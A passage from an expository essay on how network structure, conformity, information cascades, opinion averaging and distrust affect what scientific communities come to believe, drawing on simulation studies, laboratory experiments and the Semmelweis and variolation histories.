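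A community would probably struggle to use this finding on purpose, because nobody can train scientists to be biased by just the right amount, and the right amount depends on how difficult the problem is. Wu and O'Connor, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), therefore judge such mechanisms both by their effects in simulations and by whether real communities could adopt them within practical and ethical limits. By that standard, paying a few researchers to keep testing an unpopular option looks better than hiding results from their colleagues or encouraging them to be dogmatic. A funder can stop paying once the question is settled, but a dogmatic scientist may carry on.

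### Experiments with people

Several researchers have put real people into artificial networks, with mixed results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), whose experiment Angere and Olsson describe, asked participants to guess numbers for points over 15 rounds. Participants didn't know how guesses were scored, but they could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Denser networks were generally faster and less reliable. In one version of the task, a fairly good answer was easy to find but the best one was hard to find. Fully connected groups quickly settled on the fairly good answer and stayed there. Groups arranged in a lattice, where people were linked only to others nearby, were eventually more likely to find the best one.

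Mason and Watts, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), seem to have found the reverse. They ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for the highest payoff. They had designed the landscape to favour slow networks, yet the efficient networks, where news needs few steps to get from one person to another, did better. Everyone had three neighbours in every network, so the density was always 0.2. The experiments are evidence against the idea that slower communication helps in itself, but they didn't test whether people do better with fewer neighbours.

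Derex and Boyd, in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), varied how connected people were in groups of the same size and asked them to build complex solutions from simpler ones. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful, and their solutions soon became alike. Partially connected groups kept more variety and combined it into complex solutions that no fully connected group produced. This is good evidence that separation can help when progress depends on combining different discoveries, but a choice between two rival treatments doesn't depend on that.

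None of these three experiments tests the bandit model, because their participants searched among many possible solutions. A direct test would give people two options with unknown success rates, control whose results each person sees, and count how often groups abandon the better option.

Such a test would need many groups, because the model predicts a small difference. Suppose the ring finds the better option 90 per cent of the time and the complete network 85 per cent. An experimenter would need nearly 700 groups of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With six people in a group, that is more than 8,000 participants.

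## Conformity: how the wish to agree hides evidence

In most of the models so far, someone who thinks an option is better also uses it. Real people sometimes avoid the option they think is better because they don't want to differ from those around them. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, participants stated a judgment publicly after their peers had given an obviously wrong one. The participants gave the same wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time. Hundreds of later studies have confirmed the tendency, though its strength varies between people and cultures.

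Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, first published in 2021, added this tendency to Zollman's 2010 model. People still share all their results with their neighbours and still update correctly. But when they choose what to try next, they also care about matching what their neighbours did in the last round:

value of A = estimated success rate of A + k × (a − b)

value of B = estimated success rate of B + k × (b − a)

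Here a and b are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B, and k is the strength of the conformity pressure. These people want to match their neighbours for its own sake, not because their neighbours' choices seem informative, though the two motives can look the same to an observer.

### Five colleagues against one belief

Suppose A succeeds 50 per cent of the time, B succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and a doctor has credence 0.9 that B is better. She expects B to succeed 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so A is worth 0.50 to her and B 0.58. But all five of her colleagues used A in the last round. With k at 0.01, each of them adds 0.01 to the value of A and takes 0.01 from the value of B. A is now worth 0.55 and B 0.53, so she uses A.

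Her credence in B is still 0.9, and she might well recommend B to a friend in private. But because she uses A, she produces no evidence about B, and her colleagues never see the results that might have persuaded them. Good results from a neighbour could change the mind of a doctor who gave up B after a run of bad luck, but the conforming doctor already believes B is probably better. Even if she became certain of it, B would be worth only 0.10 more to her than A, which exactly equals the pressure from her five colleagues. With a sixth colleague on A, she would use A however much evidence she had for B.

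A change in her colleagues' behaviour would have more effect. If one of the five used B, the pressure towards A would fall to 0.06, and she would switch. Six doctors who all have credence 0.9 in B can keep using A indefinitely because none of them sees another use B.

### How strong the pressure has to be

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in randomly drawn connected networks, running each setting about 10,000 times. Each person ran five trials per round, with B succeeding 55 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent.

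| Strength of conformity (k) | Everyone uses B | Everyone uses A | Group stays split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.0005 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 44% | 1% |

Very weak conformity made no visible difference, but under strong conformity the groups did little better than chance. Weatherall and O'Connor argue that people who care mainly about matching one another settle on whichever option happens to be popular at the start, and in the simulations the starting beliefs were random. To check this, they added more options, only one of which was better than the rest. With k at 0.5, groups found it 34 per cent of the time among three options, 25 per cent among four and 19 per cent among five, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found the best of five options more than 88 per cent of the time.

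People's actions also didn't always match their private beliefs. With k at 0.1, all ten people used the same option in 99 per cent of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16 per cent. In about 83 per cent of runs, then, the group looked unanimous but at least one member privately disagreed. Some of these groups were using B while a few members thought A was better, so hidden disagreement doesn't always mean that the group is wrong. Still, to learn what doctors or AI safety researchers under such pressure believe, it would be better to ask them in private than to watch what they do.

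Conformity did less damage when B was much better than A, because the evidence was clearer and people gave up more by going along with the majority. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with an experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which people conformed less when told that the task was important and offered money for correct answers. On hard tasks, however, the same incentives made people conform more, presumably because they were unsure and relied on others to get the answer right. High stakes may therefore protect a group only when its members can judge the evidence for themselves.

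### Links that carry pressure as well as results

Links in this model carry pressure to conform as well as results, so the shape of the network matters more than in the basic model. With k at 0.1, groups of ten ended up using the better option in 87 per cent of runs on the ring but only 57 per cent on the wheel.

The ring does well because a person at the border between a stretch of people using A and a stretch using B can act on her own belief. She has one neighbour using each option, so the pressures to conform cancel. She also sees results for both options, so she usually learns that B is better and adopts it, which moves the border by one person. A complete network has no such borders, and everyone faces nearly the same majority. In the wheel, the person at the centre has the most influence on others but is also under the most pressure to conform.

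Weatherall and O'Connor revised the paper in 2023 to replace the two charts comparing the networks under weak and strong conformity, after Keith Dyck noticed an error in them. The percentages in the text, including those for the ring and the wheel, are the same as in the 2018 version.

Conformity can also keep a community permanently divided. When two groups, each fully connected internally, were joined by only one link and conformity was strong enough, they settled on different options in 25 to 50 per cent of runs.

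Suppose each group has five members, and one group uses A and the other B. The member of the A group with the outside link sees B's results every round and eventually learns that B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, which makes it worth 0.05 more than A. But four of her neighbours use A and only one uses B. With k at 0.01, this creates a pressure of 0.06 towards A, so she keeps using A. Her four colleagues then see only results from A, so they learn nothing about B. If k were 0.005, the pressure would be 0.03, so she would switch to B and her colleagues would begin to see its results.

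In the basic model, a single outside link was enough to correct a group that had wrongly given up on B. Here the link still brings in the evidence, but the person who receives it doesn't act on it. More outside links may not solve the problem either. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a small, close-knit group in which every member is linked to a larger population that uses B. The members all learn that B is better, but they keep using A because each has more neighbours inside the group than outside it.

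Such splits were common in simulated networks of 50 people that, like many real social networks, had tight clusters with a few links between them. They were more common when people had fewer links on average, because those networks contained more separate cliques. Removing links can therefore keep a community from settling too early but still leave part of it stuck on the worse option.

### When listeners know that people conform

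People can also hide their views in what they say. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled a group discussing which of two claims is true. In each turn, one randomly chosen person receives private evidence and then declares in favour of one claim. She chooses the declaration with the higher value:

value of a declaration = α × her credence in it + (1 − α) × the share of her neighbours who declare it

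The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the truth, and it differs from person to person. Everyone hears every declaration but wants to agree only with their neighbours, so the links in this model create pressure to conform but carry no information.

Suppose all of someone's neighbours say the claim is false. If her α is 0.8, she will say it is true only when her credence in it is above 0.625. If her α is 0.6, her credence must be above 0.83. If her α is 0.5 or less, she will never contradict them.

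Listeners don't know how much any particular person cares about the truth, but they know how this varies in the population and can allow for it. They learn little when someone agrees with unanimous neighbours, because she might have done so whatever she believed. When someone contradicts unanimous neighbours, listeners can infer that she probably cares a lot about the truth and has strong evidence. Such dissent changes listeners' beliefs more than any other kind of declaration, but it is rare. On average, people's declarations are most informative when their neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures to agree with each side cancel and what people declare depends only on what they believe.

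Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of up to 20 people for 100 turns, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The ring produced the most accurate beliefs, followed by the complete network and then the star. In a star, everyone except the person at the centre has only one neighbour, so they never have neighbours who disagree with each other. In a ring, a single dissenter can free the people on either side of her to speak honestly, because their two neighbours may then be divided. If 90 per cent of a large group declares the same thing and the dissenters are scattered at random, about 18 per cent of the people in a ring have divided neighbours, while everyone in a complete network faces a majority of nine to one. When the whole group is evenly divided, however, everyone in the complete network is free to be honest, and no other network is more informative.

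Mohseni and Williams also proved that everyone in any network will eventually believe and declare the truth. The proof assumes that some people may care almost entirely about the truth and that private evidence can sometimes be extremely strong. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that groups in their model can remain wrong permanently, so the result doesn't hold for conformity in general. The most important difference seems to be that people in Mohseni and Williams's model keep receiving private evidence whatever they say, so they have repeated chances to discover and declare the truth. In Weatherall and O'Connor's bandit model, a person who conforms stops testing the other option, so the evidence about it is never produced.

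Listeners may also fail to allow for conformity at all. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) models people who average the opinions they hear, even though speakers may have misstated them. In the model, a person has more influence on the group's eventual opinion if she is more central in the network, and less if she conforms more. A well-informed person who goes along with others in public therefore loses some influence to people who say what they think.

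### Does a mixed group feel less pressure?

A group's membership may also affect how strongly people conform. In *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2018), White participants joined groups of four to choose between college applicants. The other three members worked for the experimenters and supported clearly inferior applicants. Participants were less likely to go along with them when the group was racially mixed.

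Fazelpour and Steel (2022), in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, built this effect into a bandit model. People want to match only members of their own social group, but outsiders dilute the pressure to conform, whichever option they use. The pressure towards option A is the number of people from one's own group who used A, divided by the number of people in one's neighbourhood, oneself included. Each person gives this pressure a weight of κ and her estimate of the option's success rate a weight of 1 − κ.

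Suppose ten people are all linked to each other and all used A in the last round. If they belong to the same social group, the pressure towards A is 10/10, or 1. If they belong to two groups of five, it is 5/10, or 0.5. Someone who correctly believes that B succeeds 51 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent will switch to B only if κ is below about 0.01 in the uniform group, or about 0.02 in the mixed group.

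In the simulations, conformity made every kind of group less successful. When conformity was weak, mixed groups did better than uniform ones, and even one outsider among ten people helped. When it was stronger, mixed groups tended to split, with each social group settling on a different option, so uniform groups did better.

The benefit of mixed groups under weak conformity follows largely from the assumption that outsiders dilute the pressure to conform. Experiments such as Gaither and colleagues' support that assumption, but Fazelpour and Steel note that studies in this field are usually small. The splits depend on a stronger assumption, that people have no wish to match members of the other social group. If they had some such wish, mixed groups would probably split less often.

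Fazelpour and Steel ran a separate simulation in which people gave less weight to results from the other social group. In complete networks, moderate distrust made the community more reliable, much as missing links do. Near-total distrust made it less reliable than full trust did.

They also criticise how Weatherall and O'Connor measure pressure. In the model, each extra neighbour adds the same amount of pressure, but psychologists have found that pressure levels off once the majority is large enough. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried using the share of neighbours instead of their number, and got essentially the same results once they rescaled k. That makes the number of links less of a worry, but pressure based on a share doesn't level off either.

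### Semmelweis and the doctors of Vienna

Weatherall and O'Connor introduce their model with the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician who began working at a maternity clinic in Vienna's General Hospital in 1846. Student doctors treated the patients there, and about 10 per cent of the mothers died of childbed fever. In a neighbouring clinic run by student midwives, 3 to 4 per cent died. In 1847 a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying matter from corpses to their patients, and he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths fell sharply.

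Weatherall and O'Connor write that other doctors rejected handwashing despite its clear success, and that conformity strengthened their resistance. *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, an extract from their work published in Behavioral Scientist, presents the doctors as ignoring good evidence to fit in. They are more cautious in the paper, where they accept that nobody can know whether conformity was responsible. They suggest that doctors may instead have been almost certain beforehand that handwashing couldn't work, or may have thought Semmelweis a quack and distrusted his figures.

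Historians have questioned whether the doctors in Vienna rejected handwashing at all. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) compares deaths under Semmelweis with those under his successor, Carl Braun, who fiercely opposed his theory. While Semmelweis supervised the washing, 142 of 6,495 women died, or about 2.2 per cent. Between April 1849 and December 1853, Braun's clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at that rate. If mortality had returned to its 1846 level, there would have been about 2,200 more. Jadraque and Carter conclude that Braun probably continued the washing, as he claimed.

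Semmelweis believed that Braun had abandoned handwashing. The low death rate didn't last. According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, mortality in the clinic reached 9.1 per cent in 1854, the year after Jadraque and Carter's figures end, although the practice officially continued. We can't tell from death rates alone how carefully the doctors were washing. The same article reports that many clinicians elsewhere in Europe adopted the procedure while rejecting the theory behind it.

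If that is right, the case is almost the reverse of the doctor with five colleagues. She believes in the better treatment but doesn't use it, while these doctors used the better practice without accepting Semmelweis's explanation. Braun included infection from corpses in his list of 30 possible causes of childbed fever, and thought that washing could help against that infection. But he and others rejected Semmelweis's claim that every case came from decaying organic matter.

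Historians give several reasons for that rejection:

- Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, emphasise a doubt about cause and effect. An editorial in a Paris medical journal in 1850 argued that deaths might have fallen for some other reason, since epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably.
- Researchers whose work appears in Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) argue that the evidence was strong but didn't fit the medical thinking of the time.
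- Dana Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers suppose, which makes the rejection less puzzling. Kadar and Croft say that she misunderstands how his theory developed.
- Jadraque and Carter add that younger members of the medical faculty used his success as a weapon against his chief, Johannes Klein, which gave Klein a political reason to want him gone.

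Conformity may have reinforced any of these, but the rejection can be explained without it. The case would support the model more directly if doctors had privately believed that washing worked but avoided it in front of their colleagues.

### When imitation helps

Weatherall and O'Connor's other historical example does include such a doctor. In the early eighteenth century, the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu learned in Turkey about variolation, which protected people from smallpox by infecting a small scratch with pus from a sufferer. Her physician, Charles Maitland, oversaw the procedure on her son there. Back in England, Maitland knew that it worked but was reluctant to perform it in front of other physicians.

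The wish to fit in then helped the practice spread. In 1722 Montagu persuaded Princess Caroline, wife of the future King George II, to have two of her daughters variolated. Other noble families soon did the same, especially those with personal ties to the two women. They didn't have to run their own trials or weigh the evidence, so many of them probably gained protection sooner. A smallpox outbreak in London at the time also gave them a reason apart from fitting in. The princess could influence others without having to worry much about matching them. No one in the model is in that position, because a person with many links is under as much pressure as they exert.

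Imitation can also combine information that people have no other way to share. Weatherall and O'Connor describe another model of Zollman's, in which each person receives one piece of private evidence, states an opinion, and then adopts the majority view among her neighbours. This often makes the group more accurate. If eleven people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 25 per cent. Adopting the majority view helps when people's first opinions are better than chance, but new practices such as variolation often start out with most experts against them.

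Even in Weatherall and O'Connor's own model, conformity sometimes speeds up the spread of a good option. Suppose three people stand in a line, and only the first uses B. Her results eventually persuade the second to switch. The third, whose only neighbour is the second, then has a social reason to switch before she has seen enough results to convince her. In some simulations on the ring, stronger conformity cut the time until everyone used B by a quarter or more, with little effect on how often groups reached that point. Conformity helped in these cases because the people being copied had switched in response to evidence.

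Weatherall and O'Connor also tried letting people occasionally ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs. Groups were much less likely to get stuck when people did this often enough. Conformity still did harm in most networks, but strong conformity could now improve the outcome in the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else. People in that network agreed quickly, and sometimes wrongly, if they had no wish to conform. When the wish was strong, some kept a minority belief while going along with the majority, and when they occasionally acted on that belief, they gave their neighbours evidence that nobody would otherwise have produced.

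## Copying and averaging: how one piece of evidence is counted many times

People who don't care about fitting in may still copy one another, because other people's choices are clues to what those people know. In 1992 two papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that such copying can lead a group of fully rational people to the wrong answer. It produces an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices, so their own choices no longer reveal their private evidence. The error can spread without anyone running a new trial or giving one up.

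### Two marbles and a thousand guesses

A bag is equally likely to hold six red marbles and three blue, or six blue and three red. People take turns drawing a marble, looking at it, putting it back, and guessing aloud which colour is in the majority. Everyone hears the earlier guesses, but nobody sees anyone else's marble. A correct guess wins a prize, whatever the others guess. Someone whose evidence favours neither colour guesses the colour of her own marble.

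Each red marble doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue one halves them. Ann draws red and guesses red. Bob also draws red, which makes the odds four to one, and he guesses red too. Carol draws blue. She can work out from their guesses that Ann and Bob both drew red, so her blue marble only lowers the odds to two to one, and she guesses red. She would have guessed red whatever she drew, so Dan can't learn anything about her marble from her guess. He is in the same position she was, so he guesses red whatever he draws, as does everyone after him.

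If the bag is mostly blue, the first two people both draw red one time in nine. A wrong cascade can also start later, because early guesses may cancel out before one colour gets two ahead. Overall, the group ends up in a wrong cascade 20 per cent of the time, however many people join it. Someone who relied on her own marble would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so copying helps her. But if a hundred people showed one another their marbles and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In the bandit model, sharing every result could stop the group from gathering more evidence. Here everyone draws a marble anyway, so sharing what they drew can only help.

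A listener who understands the game will have credence 0.8 in red after the first two guesses and after a thousand. If she takes each guess as a report of a separate marble, ten guesses push her credence above 0.999. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who learn naively from those before them, and finds that the first few have far too much influence on what everyone ends up believing.

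Cascades form quickly even when the evidence is poor. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) analyse a model in which undecided people toss a coin. If each person's private evidence is right only 51 per cent of the time, the third person is in a cascade about three-quarters of the time. Seeing other people's choices raises accuracy only from 51 to about 51.3 per cent.

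Cascades are also easy to break. If someone shows the whole group one blue marble, the odds on red fall from four to one to two to one. If the next person draws blue, her odds are even and she goes by her own marble, so her guess is informative again. Conformity is different because people gain by agreeing, and a little new evidence may change nothing.

Banerjee's version shows that copying can go wrong even when people have an unlimited range of choices. People look for the one correct point on a line, and only choosing that exact point earns a reward. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. An earlier person's choice might be exactly right, so copying it is better than choosing a point nearby. If that choice was wrong, later people may all repeat it.

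### How private evidence gets out

The order in which people speak matters. If Ann speaks first and her evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Bob should follow her whatever he draws, and so should everyone after him. The whole group then relies on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones. People new to the debate about AI risk may well hear the most prominent figures first.

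It also helps if people say how confident they are. If Carol had announced a credence instead of a colour, she would have said 0.67 after drawing blue and 0.89 after drawing red, and Dan would have known which marble she drew. But a slightly wider choice of answers isn't always enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which private evidence is right 70 per cent of the time and large mistakes are much worse than small ones. If people can answer only yes or no, the first person's answer reveals her evidence. If they can also choose a middle answer, she chooses it whatever she has seen, to avoid a large mistake, and so does everyone after her. People do considerably better with five possible answers than with three.

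Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that cascades on the wrong answer can't last if there is no limit to how far one person's private evidence can move the odds. However firmly the group believes something, somebody may eventually receive evidence that outweighs that belief. In the marble game, one person's evidence can move the odds by at most a factor of two, so nobody can overturn odds of four to one on her own.

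Suppose each person privately receives a number s between 0 and 1, which multiplies the odds on blue by s / (1 − s). A number of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and numbers near 1 are very strong evidence for blue. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a distribution of this kind, in which numbers near 1 are rare but more common if the answer is blue. Suppose also that the group already thinks red is 99 times as likely as blue. Only a person whose number is above 0.99 will then say blue, which happens about 2 per cent of the time if blue is correct and 0.01 per cent of the time if red is correct. A guess of blue is therefore 199 times as likely if blue is correct, so after hearing just one, everyone should consider blue about twice as likely as red.

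The calculation assumes that listeners believe the dissenter is speaking from strong evidence and hasn't made a mistake. It is also a poor guide to how fast people learn, which can be so slow that nobody could tell it from a complete stop. And if private evidence takes even a little effort or money to obtain, people eventually stop looking for it, because they expect the group's view to be good enough. Then the occasional strong evidence on which Smith and Sørensen's result depends never appears.

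### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had participants play a game much like the one with Ann and Bob. Participants drew privately from a hidden urn, announced in turn which of two urns they thought it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Each sequence had six people, and a draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports on 45 of these sequences. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64 per cent of them, and formed but broke in 27 per cent. People whose own draw contradicted the cascade followed their draw more than a quarter of the time.

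With only six people, a cascade doesn't have to last long to reach the end. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran the game with 20 or 40 people in sequence, paying a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. In theory, almost every sequence should have ended in an unbroken cascade. Only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 did.

Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 per cent had drawn evidence against it, so the breaks were informative. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21 per cent of the time, whereas after a right cascade broke, the next was wrong less than 6 per cent of the time. Groups therefore tended to improve as the sequence went on. People gave their own evidence more weight than they should according to the theory, and this benefited those who came later.

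Other experiments found habits that make cascades worse. As Zollman reports, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) found that participants didn't realise they should ignore guesses made late in a cascade. The researchers also gave some participants evidence strong enough that it should have broken the cascade, but it didn't always do so. So people may trust their own evidence too much and still count other people's guesses too many times. Laboratory participants are also given a private draw and know exactly how reliable it is, whereas someone outside the laboratory who goes along with a common opinion may never have looked at any evidence of her own.

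### Averaging with the neighbours

In a cascade each person speaks once. In ordinary conversation people hear one another's opinions again and again and gradually adjust their own. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the standard model of this in 1974. According to Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, he wanted to show how a group could pool its opinions into a joint judgment. In each round, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she heard in the last round, usually including her own:

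new opinion = w₁ × opinion of person 1 + w₂ × opinion of person 2 + …

The weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. People pass on only their opinions, so listeners can't tell whether two neighbours reached the same opinion separately or got it from the same source.

Suppose three people are guessing how many sweets are in a jar. Maria first guesses 90, while Tom and Lena each guess 30. Maria talks to Tom and Lena, who don't talk to each other. Each person then takes the average of their own guess and the guesses they hear, so Maria averages three numbers, and Tom and Lena each average two.

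| Round | Maria | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Eventually | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

The average of the three first guesses is 50, but the group settles on 55.7 because it counts Maria's guess more than once. After the first round, her guess makes up half of Tom's opinion and half of Lena's. In the second round she averages their opinions with her own as though they were independent, which raises her first guess's share of her opinion from a third to four ninths.

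Maria's first guess ends up with a weight of 3/7 in the group's opinion, and Tom's and Lena's with 2/7 each. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) explains how to find these weights for any network in which a chain of listening leads from each person to every other, except some in which opinions cycle forever. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her. For Maria, who also listens to herself, this is 3/7 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 1/2 + 2/7 × 1/2 = 3/7. Someone with few listeners can therefore be very influential if one of those listeners is very influential.

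### When a large crowd is wise

In 2010, Golub and Matthew Jackson asked under what conditions a growing crowd that averages in this way will reach the truth, which they call being wise. They assumed that people's first opinions are independent of one another and correct on average, though any one of them may be far off. The crowd is then wise if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. Individual errors then cancel out, as they do in a large random sample.

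A star network fails this test. If Maria has 100 neighbours who talk only to her, her first guess has about 34 per cent of the influence on the group's final opinion, and each neighbour's has less than 1 per cent. That opinion is only about as accurate as the average of eight or nine independent guesses. Adding more neighbours never makes it more accurate than the average of nine, because Maria always keeps at least a third of the influence.

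*Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) notes that a growing crowd becomes wise if people weight their neighbours' opinions equally and there is a cap on how many neighbours anyone can have. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) shows that the crowd fails to become wise if every newcomer gives a fixed share of her attention to the same person. Density makes little difference in this averaging model. Everyone has the same influence in both the ring and the complete network, so both end up at the plain average of the first guesses.

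Equal influence is best only if everyone is equally well informed. Zollman points out that when some people are more reliable than others, a group does best if the more reliable people have more connections. If Maria is an expert on jars of sweets, the network that overcounts her guess may do better than one that counts every guess equally.

### How many opinions a hundred people have

Golub and Jackson's condition limits any one person's influence, but it also assumes that people's initial errors are independent. Often they are not, because people who have never spoken to one another may still have read the same article, learned the same method from the same teacher, or reasoned from the same mistaken assumption.

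There is a simple formula for what this does to a head count. Suppose n people estimate a number, their errors all have the same variance v, and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. The variance of their average estimate is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. If their errors were independent, it would be v / n. The correlated group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent people, whose size is:

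effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100 / 30.7, or about 3. As more people join, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten people are nearly as good as a thousand. Such a group would gain more by adding one person who learned about the question in a different way than by adding hundreds who are like its existing members.

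The formula is easy to misuse because r measures how strongly people's errors are correlated, which can't be inferred from agreement alone. A hundred people who measure the same table accurately will agree almost perfectly, even if their errors are unrelated. Estimating r requires questions with known answers, or good information about where people got their opinions. This makes r hard to estimate for a question such as whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and it is as hard for those who dismiss the danger as for those who fear it. A group with a low effective number may still be right, but its size adds little to the case for its view, which has to rest on the evidence its members share.

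The formula also doesn't cover a bias that everyone shares. If people's estimates tend to be 20 too high, the average of a million estimates will be about 20 too high as well, even if r is zero.

### Do people really average?

Zollman describes two experiments, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), that tested whether well-connected people have too much influence. In both, the group's estimates moved towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections, as the model predicts.

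But talking can also make a crowd more accurate. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) cites theoretical and experimental evidence of this from Becker and colleagues, who found that it happens when nobody is much more central than anyone else. In networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, estimates became more accurate as people exchanged them.

Plain averaging can't explain this, because in such a network it leaves the group's average unchanged. The average can improve if people with better guesses change them less. Suppose the right answer is 50 and three people guess 50, 80 and 80, which averages 70. If the first person doesn't move and the others go halfway to the average, they end at 50, 75 and 75, and the new average is about 67. This improvement depends on the most stubborn people also being the most accurate. If the person who didn't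 move had instead been one of those who guessed 80, the average would have moved further from 50.

Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) also found, in one experiment, that people in a small-world network, which has tight clusters joined by a few longer links, made smaller errors than people in a complete network, both individually and as a group. The averaging model doesn't predict this. Under that model, the complete network should have been among the best, since everyone in it has equal influence. The result resembles the Zollman effect, but Zollman's explanation can't account for it, because no one in this kind of experiment has a treatment to test or abandon.

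In an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2012), people failed to discount information they had already heard, but averaging couldn't explain how the groups behaved in two different networks. Double counting therefore has better support than DeGroot's exact averaging rule.

### Copying the theories that seem to work

Scientists copy methods and theories as well as opinions, and they tend to copy the ones that seem most successful. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations to see how this copying affects a scientific community. Each simulated community had 20 to 200 scientists, who studied an artificial world with patches of regular pattern among random noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network fitted to her data. Over 300 rounds, the community gathered 2,500 observations, and its members swapped data and copied parts of one another's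 theories. Scientists whose theories fitted badly were the most likely to copy.

The scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had already collected. Those data had also shaped the theory, so they counted in its favour twice. Louis and Dubova also measured how well each theory predicted new observations that the scientists never saw. In every kind of community, theories looked better to the scientists than they were, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. Copying widened the gap, but the gap appeared even when nobody copied anyone.

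The simulations varied in how strongly scientists preferred the theories that seemed most successful. A stronger preference was associated with slightly better apparent results (a correlation of 0.17) and almost no change in the average real quality of theories (−0.05). The average barely changed because the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36), as scientists dropped them, while the best quarter got much worse (−0.57). When the preference was strong, the predictions of scientists studying the same part of the world differed only about a quarter as much as when it was weak.

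Louis and Dubova then used a computer search to find the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. The search settled on a strong preference for successful theories and on theories flexible enough to fit the noise in the data. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for real success. Influence in them was about as unequal as citations are in several real sciences. This is weak evidence that real scientists behave the same way, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons, such as the advantage older papers have.

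The scientists in this model are also easier to fool than real ones. They never set data aside to test a theory built on the rest, although this is a standard precaution against the kind of error they make. Each holds only one theory at a time, and everyone in a community copies in the same way, so no one specialises in checking popular theories or pursuing neglected ones. Louis and Dubova suggest that copying success does most harm where progress depends on the best idea anyone has, and suits problems where avoiding the worst ideas matters more.

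## Distrust of those who disagree: how a community splits

Copying one another is a form of excessive trust, but a community can also go wrong because its members trust one another too little. In the basic bandit model, one outside link could rescue a group that had wrongly given up on the better option, provided that the person who heard the outsider's results believed them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) instead assumes that people believe a colleague's results less the more his opinion differs from their own. Although everyone in this model is honest, wants the truth and hears about every trial, the community often splits permanently into people who accept the better option and people who reject it.

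### Believing a result only in part

Bayes' rule applies when someone is sure that the evidence is real. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence she is unsure of. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he had seven successes in ten trials of B, and call this result E. Jill works out the credence in B she would have if E had certainly happened, and the credence she would have if it certainly hadn't. She then averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

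new credence in B = (credence given E) × P′(E) + (credence given not-E) × (1 − P′(E))

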